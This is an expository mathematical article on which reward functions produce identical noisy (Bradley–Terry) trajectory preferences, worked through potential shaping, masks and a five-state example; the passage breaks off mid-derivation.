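# Which reward functions give the same noisy preferences between trajectories

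## Rewards, returns and the model of a noisy comparison

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen at each step. For many tasks, nobody can write that function down. For example, a person may recognise a properly cleaned table without being able to give a formula for one. Reward learning starts from evidence of what a person wants and looks for a reward function that would explain that evidence. One common kind of evidence is the pairwise comparison, in which a person picks the better of two courses of behaviour, though not always consistently.

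Often more than one reward function explains the same choices. If two of them predict the same frequency for every choice, no amount of further data will tell them apart. Researchers had long known that comparisons leave this ambiguity, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) were the first to determine its extent for a standard model of noisy choice, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Most of the vocabulary below comes from their paper.

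### Environments, trajectories and returns

A reinforcement learning task is usually described as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the probability of moving to each next state s′ depends only on s and a. Another probability distribution determines where the agent starts. The reward function R(s,a,s′) gives the reward for a single transition, in which the agent takes a in s and lands in s′. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Some processes also have terminal states, where the agent stays forever and receives no reward.

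The example environment has five states and γ = 0.9. The agent starts in A or B. In A it has two actions. "Safe" leads to the terminal state T with reward 1. "Risk" leads to W with reward 4 or to L with reward −4, each with probability ½. In B, W and L, the only action leads to T with reward 0.

Here R must depend on s′ as well as on the state and action, because the same action in the same state earns 4 or −4 depending on how the coin lands.

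A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions from a starting state onward. It is possible if the environment's dynamics allow every step. A fragment is a finite stretch of consecutive transitions, and it may begin anywhere, including in a state where no episode ever starts. The return G of a trajectory or fragment is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

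The five-state environment has four possible trajectories. (Strictly each one goes on for ever, looping in T, but the loop adds nothing.)

| Trajectory | Path | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A → T | 1 |
| Win | A → W → T | 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4 |
| Loss | A → L → T | −4 + 0.9 × 0 = −4 |
| B | B → T | 0 |

A transition is possible if it has positive probability, and reachable if some possible trajectory from a starting state contains it. Going from A to W by "safe" is impossible. Going from B to T is both possible and reachable, but if episodes never began in B, it would still be possible but not reachable, because no other state leads to B. Six transitions are reachable, three out of A and one each out of B, W and L, not counting the loop in T, whose reward is 0 by definition.

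A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. In A, "safe" always gives 1, while "risk" gives ½ × 4 + ½ × (−4) = 0 on average. The optimal policy therefore chooses "safe", even though the best of the four trajectories begins with "risk".

### The logistic rule for comparisons

Suppose now that a person sees two trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂ and says which is better. In a Boltzmann comparison the person prefers the first with probability

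P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)) = σ(β(G₁ − G₂)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through ½ at x = 0. The positive number β is the inverse temperature. It says how sharply the choice responds to a difference in return: with a very large β the person nearly always picks the higher return, and with β close to 0 the choice is close to a coin toss. The temperature is 1/β. Mistakes are common when the returns are close and rare when they are far apart.

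With β = 1, the person prefers the win trajectory to the safe one with probability σ(4 − 1) = σ(3) ≈ 0.953, and the safe trajectory to the B trajectory with probability σ(1 − 0) = σ(1) ≈ 0.731. With β = 0.1, the first probability drops to σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574.

Ernst Zermelo devised the formula in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, which is why it is usually called the Bradley–Terry model. In its original form, each item i has a positive strength πᵢ, and i beats j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Setting πᵢ = exp(βGᵢ) gives the Boltzmann comparison.

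*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many justifications for this curve. A well-known one starts from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. For a set of options T and a smaller set S inside it, the axiom requires that the probability of choosing i from S equal the probability of choosing i from T, divided by the total probability of choosing a member of S from T. Removing options therefore rescales the chances of the rest without changing their ratios. Let the strength πᵢ of option i be the probability of choosing it from T. When S contains only i and j, the probability of choosing i is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

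Another route goes through random errors of perception. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set it out, a person does not perceive an option's exact value but the value plus a random error, and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, whose cumulative form is exp(−e⁻ˣ)), the logistic formula follows. The calculation is short. Let d = β(G₁ − G₂), with errors ε₁ and ε₂. The person picks the first option when ε₂ < ε₁ + d. Averaging over ε₁ and substituting u = e^(−ε₁) gives

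∫₀^∞ exp(−u(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) du = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) = σ(d).

Normally distributed errors would instead give the curve of the Thurstone–Mosteller model, though Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data very similarly.

Neither route involves returns. Luce's axiom gives each trajectory a strength, but it takes a separate assumption to make the logarithm of that strength proportional to a discounted sum of rewards. The model also rules out some patterns of preference. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no assignment of scores can reproduce the circular preferences. They also point out that n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own probability, but the model generates all of these probabilities from n − 1 free numbers. For the four trajectories above, three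 numbers determine all six probabilities.

### From chess ratings to learned rewards

The formula entered modern reward learning largely through *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. They trained a neural network to assign a reward to each step so that the logistic formula, applied to the summed rewards of the two clips, predicted the answers as well as possible. Meanwhile, the agent learned to maximise the network's current predicted rewards. The researchers compared the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

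Their version differs from the textbook formula in three ways. The clips were fragments that generally began in different states. Rewards within a clip were not discounted, which assumes that the viewer does not care when in the clip something happens. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. Under that assumption, the predicted probability never rises above 0.95, whereas the plain logistic curve can get arbitrarily close to 1.

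The same rule is now standard in training language models, where a person compares two responses to one prompt and a reward model learns to score the preferred response higher.

All these authors knew that the data don't fully determine the rewards. Christiano and colleagues noted that the overall level of the rewards is underdetermined, and they rescaled the learned rewards to have mean zero and a constant spread. Fang and colleagues state the general result that the Bradley–Terry model determines scores only up to an additive constant, because its formula depends only on the differences between them. Zeng and colleagues make much the same point about choices between single actions, where the best-fitting reward is unique once the reward of one reference action is fixed.

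For separate items such as chess players, that constant is the only thing left undetermined. A trajectory's return, however, is a sum of rewards over several transitions, and in most environments trajectories share transitions. Many assignments of rewards to transitions may give the same returns, and it is not obvious in advance which ones do.

### Equivalence classes and what "up to" means

A source of data can be modelled as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the data f(R) that a person with that reward function would generate. For Boltzmann comparisons, f(R) is the list of choice probabilities for all pairs of possible trajectories, at a given β. This is an idealisation, since a real data set contains a finite number of answers and gives only estimates of the probabilities. It separates uncertainty about R that would remain after any number of comparisons from uncertainty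 that more comparisons could remove.

Two reward functions are equivalent for f if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The equivalence class of R is the set of all reward functions equivalent to it, and every reward function belongs to exactly one such class. A learner with unlimited data can find the right class but cannot tell which reward function in it is the true one. An invariance of f is a change to the reward function that leaves f(R) unchanged.

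Skalse and colleagues say that f determines R up to a set of transformations when that set describes the classes exactly. This means that applying any transformation in the set leaves the data unchanged, and that whenever two reward functions give the same data, some transformation in the set turns one into the other. Similarly, a list of the height differences between the people in a room determines their heights up to adding the same amount to everyone's height. When a result lists several kinds of transformation, it allows any combination of them.

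Whether a large equivalence class is a problem depends on how the reward function will be used. If every member of the class has the same optimal policies, someone who only wants an optimal policy can use any member.

### The transformations

The most important transformation is potential shaping. Pick a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and replace each reward by

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

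Potential shaping adds 0.9Φ(s) to the reward for entering a state s and subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for leaving it. Suppose Φ is 10 at W and 0 everywhere else. The reward for landing in W after "risk" rises from 4 to 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, and the reward for going from W to T falls from 0 to −10. The return of the win trajectory is then 13 + 0.9 × (−10) = 4, as before.

The idea goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell, who wanted to give agents extra rewards as hints during training without changing which behaviour is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), they proved that shaping of this form always preserves the optimal policies, and that other added rewards can lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the environment.

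Φ must be zero at terminal states. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains this intuitively. Each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but no transition follows the last one to subtract the potential it added. A potential of 5 at a terminal state T would therefore leave an uncancelled bonus in every episode that ends there.

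Potential shaping is k-initial if Φ takes the same value k at every possible starting state. In the five-state environment, this means Φ(A) = Φ(B) = k, while Φ(W) and Φ(L) can take any value.

Successor-state redistribution, or S′-redistribution, changes the rewards for the different outcomes of one action in one state while keeping their expected value the same. For example, it could replace the 4 and −4 that follow "risk" with 10 and −10, or with 0 and 0. An agent that maximizes only its average return has no reason to behave differently after such a change.

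A mask changes rewards arbitrarily on a given set of transitions and leaves all other rewards unchanged. The set usually consists of impossible transitions or unreachable ones. Intuitively, their rewards don't matter because they are never collected. Masking impossible transitions is a special case of S′-redistribution, because an outcome with probability zero contributes nothing to the expected value.

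Positive linear scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, like a change of currency.

All of these preserve the optimal policies, except masks that reach beyond impossible transitions, which can change what is optimal in states the agent never visits. Preserving choice probabilities is a different requirement, and a stricter one when β is known. Skalse and colleagues proved that Boltzmann comparisons of possible trajectories determine R up to k-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions. In the five-state environment every transition that matters is reachable, so only six rewards need to be considered: 1, 4 and −4 on the transitions out of A, and the zeros on those out of B, W and L. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, which other values for these six would give the same preference probabilities for all six pairs, including 0.953 for win over safe and 0.731 for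 safe over B?

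## From choice probabilities to returns, and from returns to rewards

Skalse and colleagues prove that k-initial potential shaping and masks of unreachable transitions leave every choice probability unchanged, and that nothing else does. The first claim is easy to prove, but the second is harder. Both arguments use returns, so the proof starts by establishing how much we can infer about returns from the choice probabilities.

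### Turning probabilities into returns

The logistic function is strictly increasing, so it has an inverse. Let P be the probability that the person prefers trajectory ξ₁ to trajectory ξ₂. The odds P/(1 − P) equal exp(β(G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂))), because the denominators cancel. Taking logarithms gives

G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂) = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).

Anyone who knows β can turn the log-odds of a choice into a difference in return. In the five-state environment with β = 1, the probability 0.953 of choosing win over safe gives a return difference of 3, and the probability 0.731 of choosing safe over B gives a difference of 1.

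Now pick one trajectory as a reference and compare all the others with it. With B as the reference, the results are:

| Trajectory | Probability of preferring it to B | Its return minus B's return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.731 | 1 |
| Win | 0.982 | 4 |
| Loss | 0.018 | −4 |

The four returns must therefore be c + 1, c + 4, c − 4 and c, where c is the additive constant that the Bradley–Terry model always leaves undetermined. The remaining three pairs add no information. For example, if win is 4 above B and safe is 1 above B, then win must be 3 above safe.

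Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) state this step separately in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, for tasks of a fixed finite length with rewards attached to states. The change of setting makes no difference here because the argument doesn't depend on how returns are computed from rewards. The rest of the proof uses that computation and no longer involves β or probabilities.

### What shaping does to a return

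Take a fragment that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Potential shaping adds γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) to the reward at step t, and the return multiplies that by γᵗ. The total change is

Σₜ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to n − 1.

Everything in the middle cancels, because each step subtracts what the previous one added. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. A full trajectory has no last state, but with finitely many states Φ is bounded, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. What remains is

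G′(ξ) = G(ξ) − Φ(s₀),

where G′ is the return under the shaped reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest thinking of Φ as a credit assigned to each state. Any trajectory that starts in s loses Φ(s), whatever happens later. The win trajectory starts in A, and Φ(A) = 0, so its return stayed at 4 when only W had a potential.

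Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the route. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual transitions around a cycle can have nonzero shaping rewards, which may even all be positive. Only the discounted total is fixed, which is enough to ensure that no policy can raise its shaped return by repeating a cycle.

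Jenner and colleagues show that the bound on Φ also matters in environments with infinitely many states. Suppose the agent walks along an endless line of states 0, 1, 2, … and let Φ(n) = 1/γⁿ. Each shaping reward is then γ/γⁿ⁺¹ − 1/γⁿ = 0, so the return does not change, whereas the formula above gives a decrease of Φ(0) = 1. The formula fails because the leftover term γⁿΦ(n) equals 1 at every step instead of tending to 0. This cannot happen with finitely many states, because Φ is then always bounded.

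The easy half of the theorem now follows. If Φ equals k at every possible starting state, shaping lowers every return by k, so the differences between returns stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities. A mask of unreachable transitions also has no effect, because none of the trajectories being compared contains such a transition.

To preserve the choice probabilities, the potential must have the same value at every starting state. Suppose Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 0. The return of the safe trajectory drops from 1 to −1 while that of the B trajectory stays at 0, so the probability of preferring safe to B falls from 0.731 to 0.269. The optimal policy stays the same because the agent does not choose where it starts, but a person comparing the two trajectories would now usually pick the B trajectory. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves more generally that whenever two distributions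 over trajectories have different distributions of starting states, some potential reverses the preference between them.

### Why nothing else survives

For the harder half, suppose that R and R′ give the same choice probabilities at the same β. By the inversion of the logistic, their returns differ by a constant, so there is a number k with

G′(ξ) = G(ξ) − k

for every possible trajectory ξ from a starting state. The task is to show that R′ comes from R by k-initial potential shaping and a mask. The difficulty is that the assumption is about whole trajectories from the start, and the conclusion is about single transitions anywhere in the environment. Skalse and colleagues get from one to the other, in their Lemma B.3, by cutting trajectories in two.

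Take any reachable state s, and any possible trajectory ξ that begins in s. Because s is reachable, some possible fragment ζ leads to it from a starting state, say in n steps. Following ζ and then ξ gives a possible trajectory from a starting state, with return

G(ζ then ξ) = G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ).

The same holds for G′. Subtract one equation from the other. The left-hand sides differ by k, so

k = G(ζ) − G′(ζ) + γⁿ(G(ξ) − G′(ξ)),

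and therefore

G(ξ) − G′(ξ) = (k − G(ζ) + G′(ζ)) / γⁿ.

The right-hand side does not contain ξ, so the gap between G and G′ must be the same for any two trajectories that begin in s, however they continue. The left-hand side does not contain ζ, so the route into s makes no difference either. The gap therefore depends only on s, and we call it Φ(s).

This Φ is a k-initial potential. At a starting state, ζ can be the empty fragment, with n = 0 and no rewards, so the formula gives Φ(s) = k. At a terminal state, both returns are 0, so Φ(s) = 0.

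It remains to check single transitions. Take a reachable transition from s to s′ by action a, let ξ′ be any possible trajectory from s′, and let ξ be the transition followed by ξ′. Then G(ξ) = R(s,a,s′) + γG(ξ′), which means that the reward of the transition is a difference of two returns, G(ξ) − γG(ξ′). The same is true of R′ and G′, and so

R′(s,a,s′) − R(s,a,s′) = (G′(ξ) − γG′(ξ′)) − (G(ξ) − γG(ξ′))
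= γ(G(ξ′) − G′(ξ′)) − (G(ξ) − G′(ξ))
= γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is exactly potential shaping. R and R′ may differ arbitrarily on unreachable transitions, and the mask accounts for these differences, which completes the proof.

The construction can recover the potential from the example's two reward functions alone, one with 4 and 0 along the win trajectory and the other with 13 and −10. All four returns agree, so k = 0. From W onward, the return is 0 under the original rewards and −10 under the new ones, so Φ(W) = 0 − (−10) = 10. The route into W gives the same value, (0 − 4 + 13)/0.9 = 10.

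Jenner and colleagues have a shorter proof of a closely related result. They consider the difference D = R′ − R and assume that, from any given state, all infinite trajectories have the same return under D. They set Φ(s) to minus that return, and D = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) follows in one line. Their proof is shorter because they assume equal returns under D for trajectories from the same state, whichever state that is. Comparisons of full trajectories establish this only for the starting states, and the fragment ζ extends it to all the others.

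### Six rewards, three numbers

The question at the end of the previous section now has an answer. Write w for Φ(W) and l for Φ(L). The reward functions that give the same six probabilities are exactly these:

| Transition | Original reward | General form | With w = 10, l = −5, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → T (safe) | 1 | 1 − k | −1 |
| A → W (risk) | 4 | 4 + 0.9w − k | 11 |
| A → L (risk) | −4 | −4 + 0.9l − k | −10.5 |
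| B → T | 0 | −k | −2 |
| W → T | 0 | −w | −10 |
| L → T | 0 | −l | 5 |

The rewards in the last column give returns of −1 for safe, 11 − 9 = 2 for win, −10.5 + 4.5 = −6 for loss and −2 for B. Each return is 2 lower than before, so a person with these rewards would make every choice with the same probability as a person with the original ones, although hardly any of the rewards resemble the originals.

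In this environment, counting is enough to confirm the theorem without the lemma. The data fix three numbers, the returns of safe, win and loss relative to B. Writing r for the unknown rewards, these are three linear equations:

r(A→T) − r(B→T) = 1
r(A→W) + 0.9 r(W→T) − r(B→T) = 4
r(A→L) + 0.9 r(L→T) − r(B→T) = −4

The three equations are independent because each contains a reward that the others lack. With six unknowns, their solutions therefore form a three-dimensional set. Every member of the family in the table solves the equations, and the family is also three-dimensional, because its last three rows give k, w and l directly. The family is therefore the whole set of solutions.

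The parameters w and l determine when a reward arrives. With w = −4/0.9 and the other two at 0, landing in W gives a reward of 0 and leaving it gives a reward of about 4.44, which is worth 4 after discounting. No comparison of full trajectories could show whether the person values reaching W or what comes next, because in this environment neither happens without the other.

In general, the free numbers are k and one potential for each reachable state that is neither a starting state nor terminal. (This assumes that no starting state is terminal; otherwise k would have to be 0.) Larger environments usually have many more transitions than states, so the data fix a larger share of the rewards. For example, a 10 × 10 grid of reachable cells, with one starting cell, one terminal cell and four deterministic moves from every non-terminal cell, has 99 × 4 = 396 rewards. The class has 98 + 1 = 99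 dimensions, and comparisons fix the other 297 dimensions.

### Comparisons against numerical returns

If the person instead reports the return of each trajectory as a number, the data determine R up to zero-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions, as Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 3.7. The proof uses the same lemma with k = 0. In the example, four numbers are then known instead of three. The person would report 0 for the B trajectory, which forces k = 0 and leaves only w and l free.

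So replacing exact scores with noisy choices loses only one number, no matter how large the environment is. This is perhaps surprising, since each comparison only records which trajectory the person chose. The extra information comes from how often they choose each one. If a person picks win over safe 95% of the time, that frequency shows how much better win is, whereas always picking win would show only that it is better. Theorem 3.9, the result about Boltzmann comparisons, then follows from inverting the logistic and applying Lemma B.3.

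The missing number is a constant added to every return, which is not the same as a constant added to every reward. Adding 1 to all six rewards in the example raises the safe return to 2 and the win return to 5 + 0.9 = 5.9, because the win trajectory includes the bonus twice. The difference between the returns grows from 3 to 3.9, and the probability of preferring win to safe rises from 0.953 to 0.980, so comparisons in this environment can reveal a bonus for every step. They could not do so if there were no terminal states. Skalse and Abate note that adding c to every reward would then be the same as shaping with the constant potential Φ = c/(γ − 1), which is −10 in every state for c = 1 and γ = 0.9. That potential is k-initial, so shaping with it doesn't change the choice probabilities. Terminal states rule it out because Φ must be 0 there.

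### What the proof takes for granted

The argument uses exact probabilities, which require unlimited data. With finite data, lopsided comparisons are the hardest to use, because the log-odds change very quickly when P is near 0 or 1. In the example, a person prefers loss to win about once in 3,000 comparisons. If that pair is compared a thousand times, there is roughly a 70% chance that the person never prefers loss, and the estimated difference would then be infinite. It is better to compare win and loss each with B. A thousand comparisons of each pair would put the difference between win and loss at about 8, with a standard error of about 0.34.

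*ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for a finite data set to have a unique best-fitting set of scores, up to an additive constant. Draw a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each recorded choice. The graph must be strongly connected, meaning that following the arrows can lead from any item to any other. The condition fails if a trajectory never wins, because no arrow leads out of it.

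The theorem also assumes a probability for every pair of possible trajectories from starting states. As the table of comparisons with B shows, the proof needs only a chain of comparisons linking any two trajectories, so that the log-odds along the chain can be added up. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same condition, that trajectories be compared directly or indirectly, and states that its guarantee does not extend to trajectories outside the data. If nobody ever compared the loss trajectory with anything, the third equation above would disappear and the class would gain a dimension. Leaving out comparisons between different starting states also enlarges the class, as the next section explains.

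The learner must also know γ, because it appears in the definition of shaping. Rewards of 13 and −10 along the win trajectory give the same return as the original 4 and 0 only when γ = 0.9. If the person does not discount, they add up to 3, and the probability of preferring win to safe is σ(2) ≈ 0.881 instead of 0.953. An error in β instead rescales every return difference by the same factor.

The most demanding assumption is that the person really chooses by the logistic rule. Lang and colleagues say outright that this is false in practice, though they regard it as an optimistic simplification for their purposes. How much the theorem depends on it becomes clear in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which relaxes the rule in two ways. The multiplier β may differ from pair to pair, because people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, and each pair may have a default,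 a leaning towards one option that has nothing to do with its value. The log-odds for options i and j with values vᵢ and vⱼ are then

ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ),

where ηᵢⱼ is the default. Now any values fit any probabilities. Suppose someone insists that the win trajectory is worth 3 less than the safe one. With βᵢⱼ = 1 and a default of 6 in favour of win, the log-odds are 6 − 3 = 3, and the predicted probability is the same 0.953 as before. More comparisons of the same kind cannot settle the matter, since the defaults can absorb whatever they show.

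If there were no defaults but attention could still vary, we could learn only the order of the returns from the data. Values of 100, 3, 2 and 1 for win, safe, B and loss would fit just as well as 4, 1, 0 and −4. We can infer a difference in return of 3 from a frequency of 95% only because one known β applies to every pair.

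## How the choice of trajectories decides which potentials survive

The result about k-initial shaping holds when people compare all pairs of possible trajectories that run from a starting state to the end. Real data sets often don't meet this condition. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, used short clips, and other researchers compare only trajectories that begin in the same state. What we can learn about the rewards depends on which trajectories are compared.

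Most of the work is already done, because potential shaping changes the return of any fragment with n transitions, from s₀ to sₙ, by

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Shaping a reward with a potential Φ changes the return of a fragment from s₀ to sₙ by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Choice probabilities depend only on differences between returns, so the potential leaves these probabilities unchanged exactly when this change is the same for both members of every pair that people compare. For a full trajectory, the first term is zero, so the change is −Φ(s₀). For the empty fragment, which has one state and no transitions, the two terms cancel and the change is 0.

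The rule determines which potentials survive. Establishing whether any change other than shaping also survives takes a separate argument for each kind of data.

### One starting state or several

If every episode begins in the same state, every potential is k-initial, because k is the value of Φ at that state, so no potential shaping changes the preferences. Suppose the five-state environment always started in A. The trajectories would be safe, win and loss, with two independent differences in return, and no choice of Φ(A), Φ(W) and Φ(L) would change either one. The reward for going from B to T would also be arbitrary, since no episode would pass through B.

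With B back as a second starting state, shaping can become visible. Let Φ be 2 at B and 0 everywhere else. Among the six rewards, only the one from B to T changes, from 0 to −2. With β = 1, the probabilities become:

| Comparison | Original rewards | With Φ(B) = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe over B | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| Win over B | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| Loss over B | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| Win over safe | 0.953 | 0.953 |

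The optimal policy stays the same, as it did when A had a potential of 2. The only difference is that a person with the new rewards dislikes episodes that start in B, and this dislike shows when they compare trajectories that start in different states.

The restriction to k-initial potentials depends on the easily overlooked assumption that the person attaches no reward to the start itself. Any environment with several starting states can be rewritten with a single artificial one, d, from which chance sends the agent to A or B. All shaping survives in the new environment because it has only one starting state, but it also has two new rewards, for going from d to A and from d to B, and these depend on the potential. With Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(d) = 0, the reward for landing in B becomes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which exactly cancels the −2 that follows one step later, since that is discounted to −1.8. If starting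 somewhere earns nothing, both new rewards must stay at 0, so 0.9Φ(A) and 0.9Φ(B) must both equal Φ(d), and A and B must again have the same potential.

### Comparisons within a shared starting state

Researchers often avoid comparing trajectories with different starting states. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, for example, defines preferences between individual trajectories only when they share a starting state. In language-model training, the shared prompt serves as the starting state.

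If two trajectories start in the same state s₀, shaping with a potential Φ lowers both returns by Φ(s₀). The preference between them therefore stays the same for every potential, however many starting states there are. The only other transformation that preserves these preferences is a mask of unreachable transitions, which changes the rewards of those transitions alone. We can prove this by adapting Skalse and colleagues' argument from the previous section.

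Suppose that R and R′ give the same choice probability for every pair of possible trajectories with a common starting state. Inverting the logistic function now gives a separate constant for each starting state i, instead of a single k for the whole environment:

G′(ξ) = G(ξ) − kᵢ for every possible trajectory ξ that begins in i.

Let ζ be a possible fragment that leads from starting state i to a reachable state s in n steps, and let ξ be any possible trajectory from s. The same cut at s as before gives

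G(ξ) − G′(ξ) = (kᵢ − G(ζ) + G′(ζ)) / γⁿ.

The left-hand side does not contain i, so the gap again depends only on s, even if the agent can reach s from several starting states with different constants. We write Φ(s) for this gap, which is 0 at terminal states and kᵢ at starting state i. The rest of the earlier proof does not involve starting states, so R′ comes from R by potential shaping with Φ and a mask of unreachable transitions. The only difference is that the constants kᵢ no longer have to be equal.

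Skalse and Abate prove the version for a single state in their Proposition 89. The returns of two reward functions differ by a constant k on all trajectories from a state s exactly when one reward function comes from the other by potential shaping with Φ(s) = −k. If only possible trajectories count, the reward functions may also differ arbitrarily on transitions that the agent cannot reach from s. Applying the proposition separately to each starting state gives several potentials, which agree wherever the agent can arrive from more than one start because each equals the difference between the returns G and G′.

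In the five-state environment, only the three pairs among safe, win and loss remain. They fix two numbers, and the other four, Φ(A), Φ(B), Φ(W) and Φ(L), are free. The B trajectory has no other trajectory to be compared with, so its reward could be anything.

One comparison between safe and B would fix Φ(A) − Φ(B) and return us to the smaller class. In general, Φ must have the same value at two starting states exactly when a chain of comparisons connects them. If there are m starting states and none is terminal, connecting them all therefore fixes m − 1 more numbers than comparing only trajectories that start in the same state. This is often a small gain, since an environment with 10 starting states gains only 9 numbers even if it has thousands of transitions.

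### Trajectories that stop early

A recorded trajectory must be finite. When the recording stops after n steps in a non-terminal state, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer disappears, so the potential at the last state affects the comparison.

For long recordings this hardly matters. Suppose two recordings start in the same state and stop after 50 steps, in states whose potentials differ by 10. With γ = 0.9, shaping changes the difference between their returns by 0.9⁵⁰ × 10 ≈ 0.05. With β = 1, that changes the choice probability by at most about 1.3 percentage points. Detecting this change would take thousands of comparisons, so in practice such recordings behave much like complete trajectories.

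Comparing a full trajectory with a fragment that stops at W shows whether the person values reaching W or what comes next. The previous section found that no comparison of full trajectories could show this. Under the original rewards, the fragment from A to W has return 4, the same as the full win trajectory, so the person picks each half the time. Under the shaped rewards with Φ(W) = 10, the fragment has return 13 while the full trajectory still has 4, so the person picks the fragment with probability σ(9) ≈ 0.9999.

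If people compare all possible fragments that begin in a starting state, including the empty ones, no shaping survives. Let D = R′ − R be the difference between two reward functions that fit the same data. The empty fragment has return 0 under any reward function, so every other fragment in the data must have return 0 under D, or its comparison with the empty fragment would change. Extending a fragment of n transitions by one more transition x changes its return under D by γⁿD(x). The return is 0 before and after, so D(x) = 0. Every reachable transition can come last in such a fragment, so R and R′ agree on all reachable transitions.

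This works only if the viewer counts just the rewards in the recording. A viewer who also considers what would happen after the agent stops at W is answering a different question, which a later section covers.

### Fragments that begin anywhere

When fragments may begin in any state, the proof is even shorter. Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues states that Boltzmann comparisons of all possible fragments determine R up to a mask of impossible transitions. Their proof compares the fragment that consists of a single transition (s,a,s′) with the empty fragment at s. The first has return R(s,a,s′) and the second has return 0. If P is the probability of preferring the transition to the empty fragment, then

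R(s,a,s′) = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).

So one can find the reward of each possible transition from a single comparison with the empty fragment. In the example, the person prefers the transition from A to W over the empty fragment with probability σ(4) ≈ 0.982, and is indifferent between the transition from W to T and the empty fragment. Under the rewards with Φ(W) = 10, the probabilities of preferring these transitions over the empty fragment would be σ(13), which is almost 1, and σ(−10), which is almost 0.

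These comparisons also reach transitions that no episode contains, such as the one from B to T if episodes never began in B.

Shaping the reward with a potential Φ could leave the preferences unchanged only if γΦ(s′) = Φ(s) for every possible transition. Φ would then grow by a factor of 1/γ at each step, which is impossible with finitely many states unless Φ is 0 everywhere.

Replacing numerical returns with noisy choices loses only the constant added to every return when the trajectories are full, and loses nothing when they are fragments. Skalse and colleagues show that the numerical returns of all possible fragments determine R up to the same mask as noisy choices between them do. The constant is not lost with fragments because the empty fragment has return 0 under every reward function, which gives a reference point that full trajectories lack.

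Comparisons between fragments of different lengths can replace comparisons with the empty fragment, which would be strange to ask a person to make. Suppose people compare all possible fragments with one or two transitions, and again let D be the difference between two reward functions that fit. Every such fragment must have the same return c under D. A single transition x has return D(x), so D(x) = c for every possible x. A pair then has return c + γc, which must also equal c, so c = 0. The two reward functions therefore agree on every possible transition, just as they do when the data include the empty fragment.

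### Fragments of one length

Experimenters usually show clips of equal length, so the comparisons include neither the empty fragment nor fragments of different lengths. Skalse and colleagues note that this restriction would create additional invariances, but they do not work out which. At least when γ is below 1 and there are no terminal states, a direct calculation shows that the only additional invariance is adding the same number to the reward of every possible transition.

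Suppose that people compare all possible fragments with exactly n transitions, and that R and R′ give the same probabilities. Every one of these fragments then has the same return c under D = R′ − R. Take any possible sequence of n + 1 transitions x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. It contains two overlapping fragments of length n, one without the last transition and one without the first:

D(x₀) + γD(x₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹D(xₙ₋₁) = c
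D(x₁) + γD(x₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹D(xₙ) = c

Multiply the second equation by γ and subtract it from the first. Everything in the middle cancels, and

D(x₀) = c(1 − γ) + γⁿD(xₙ).

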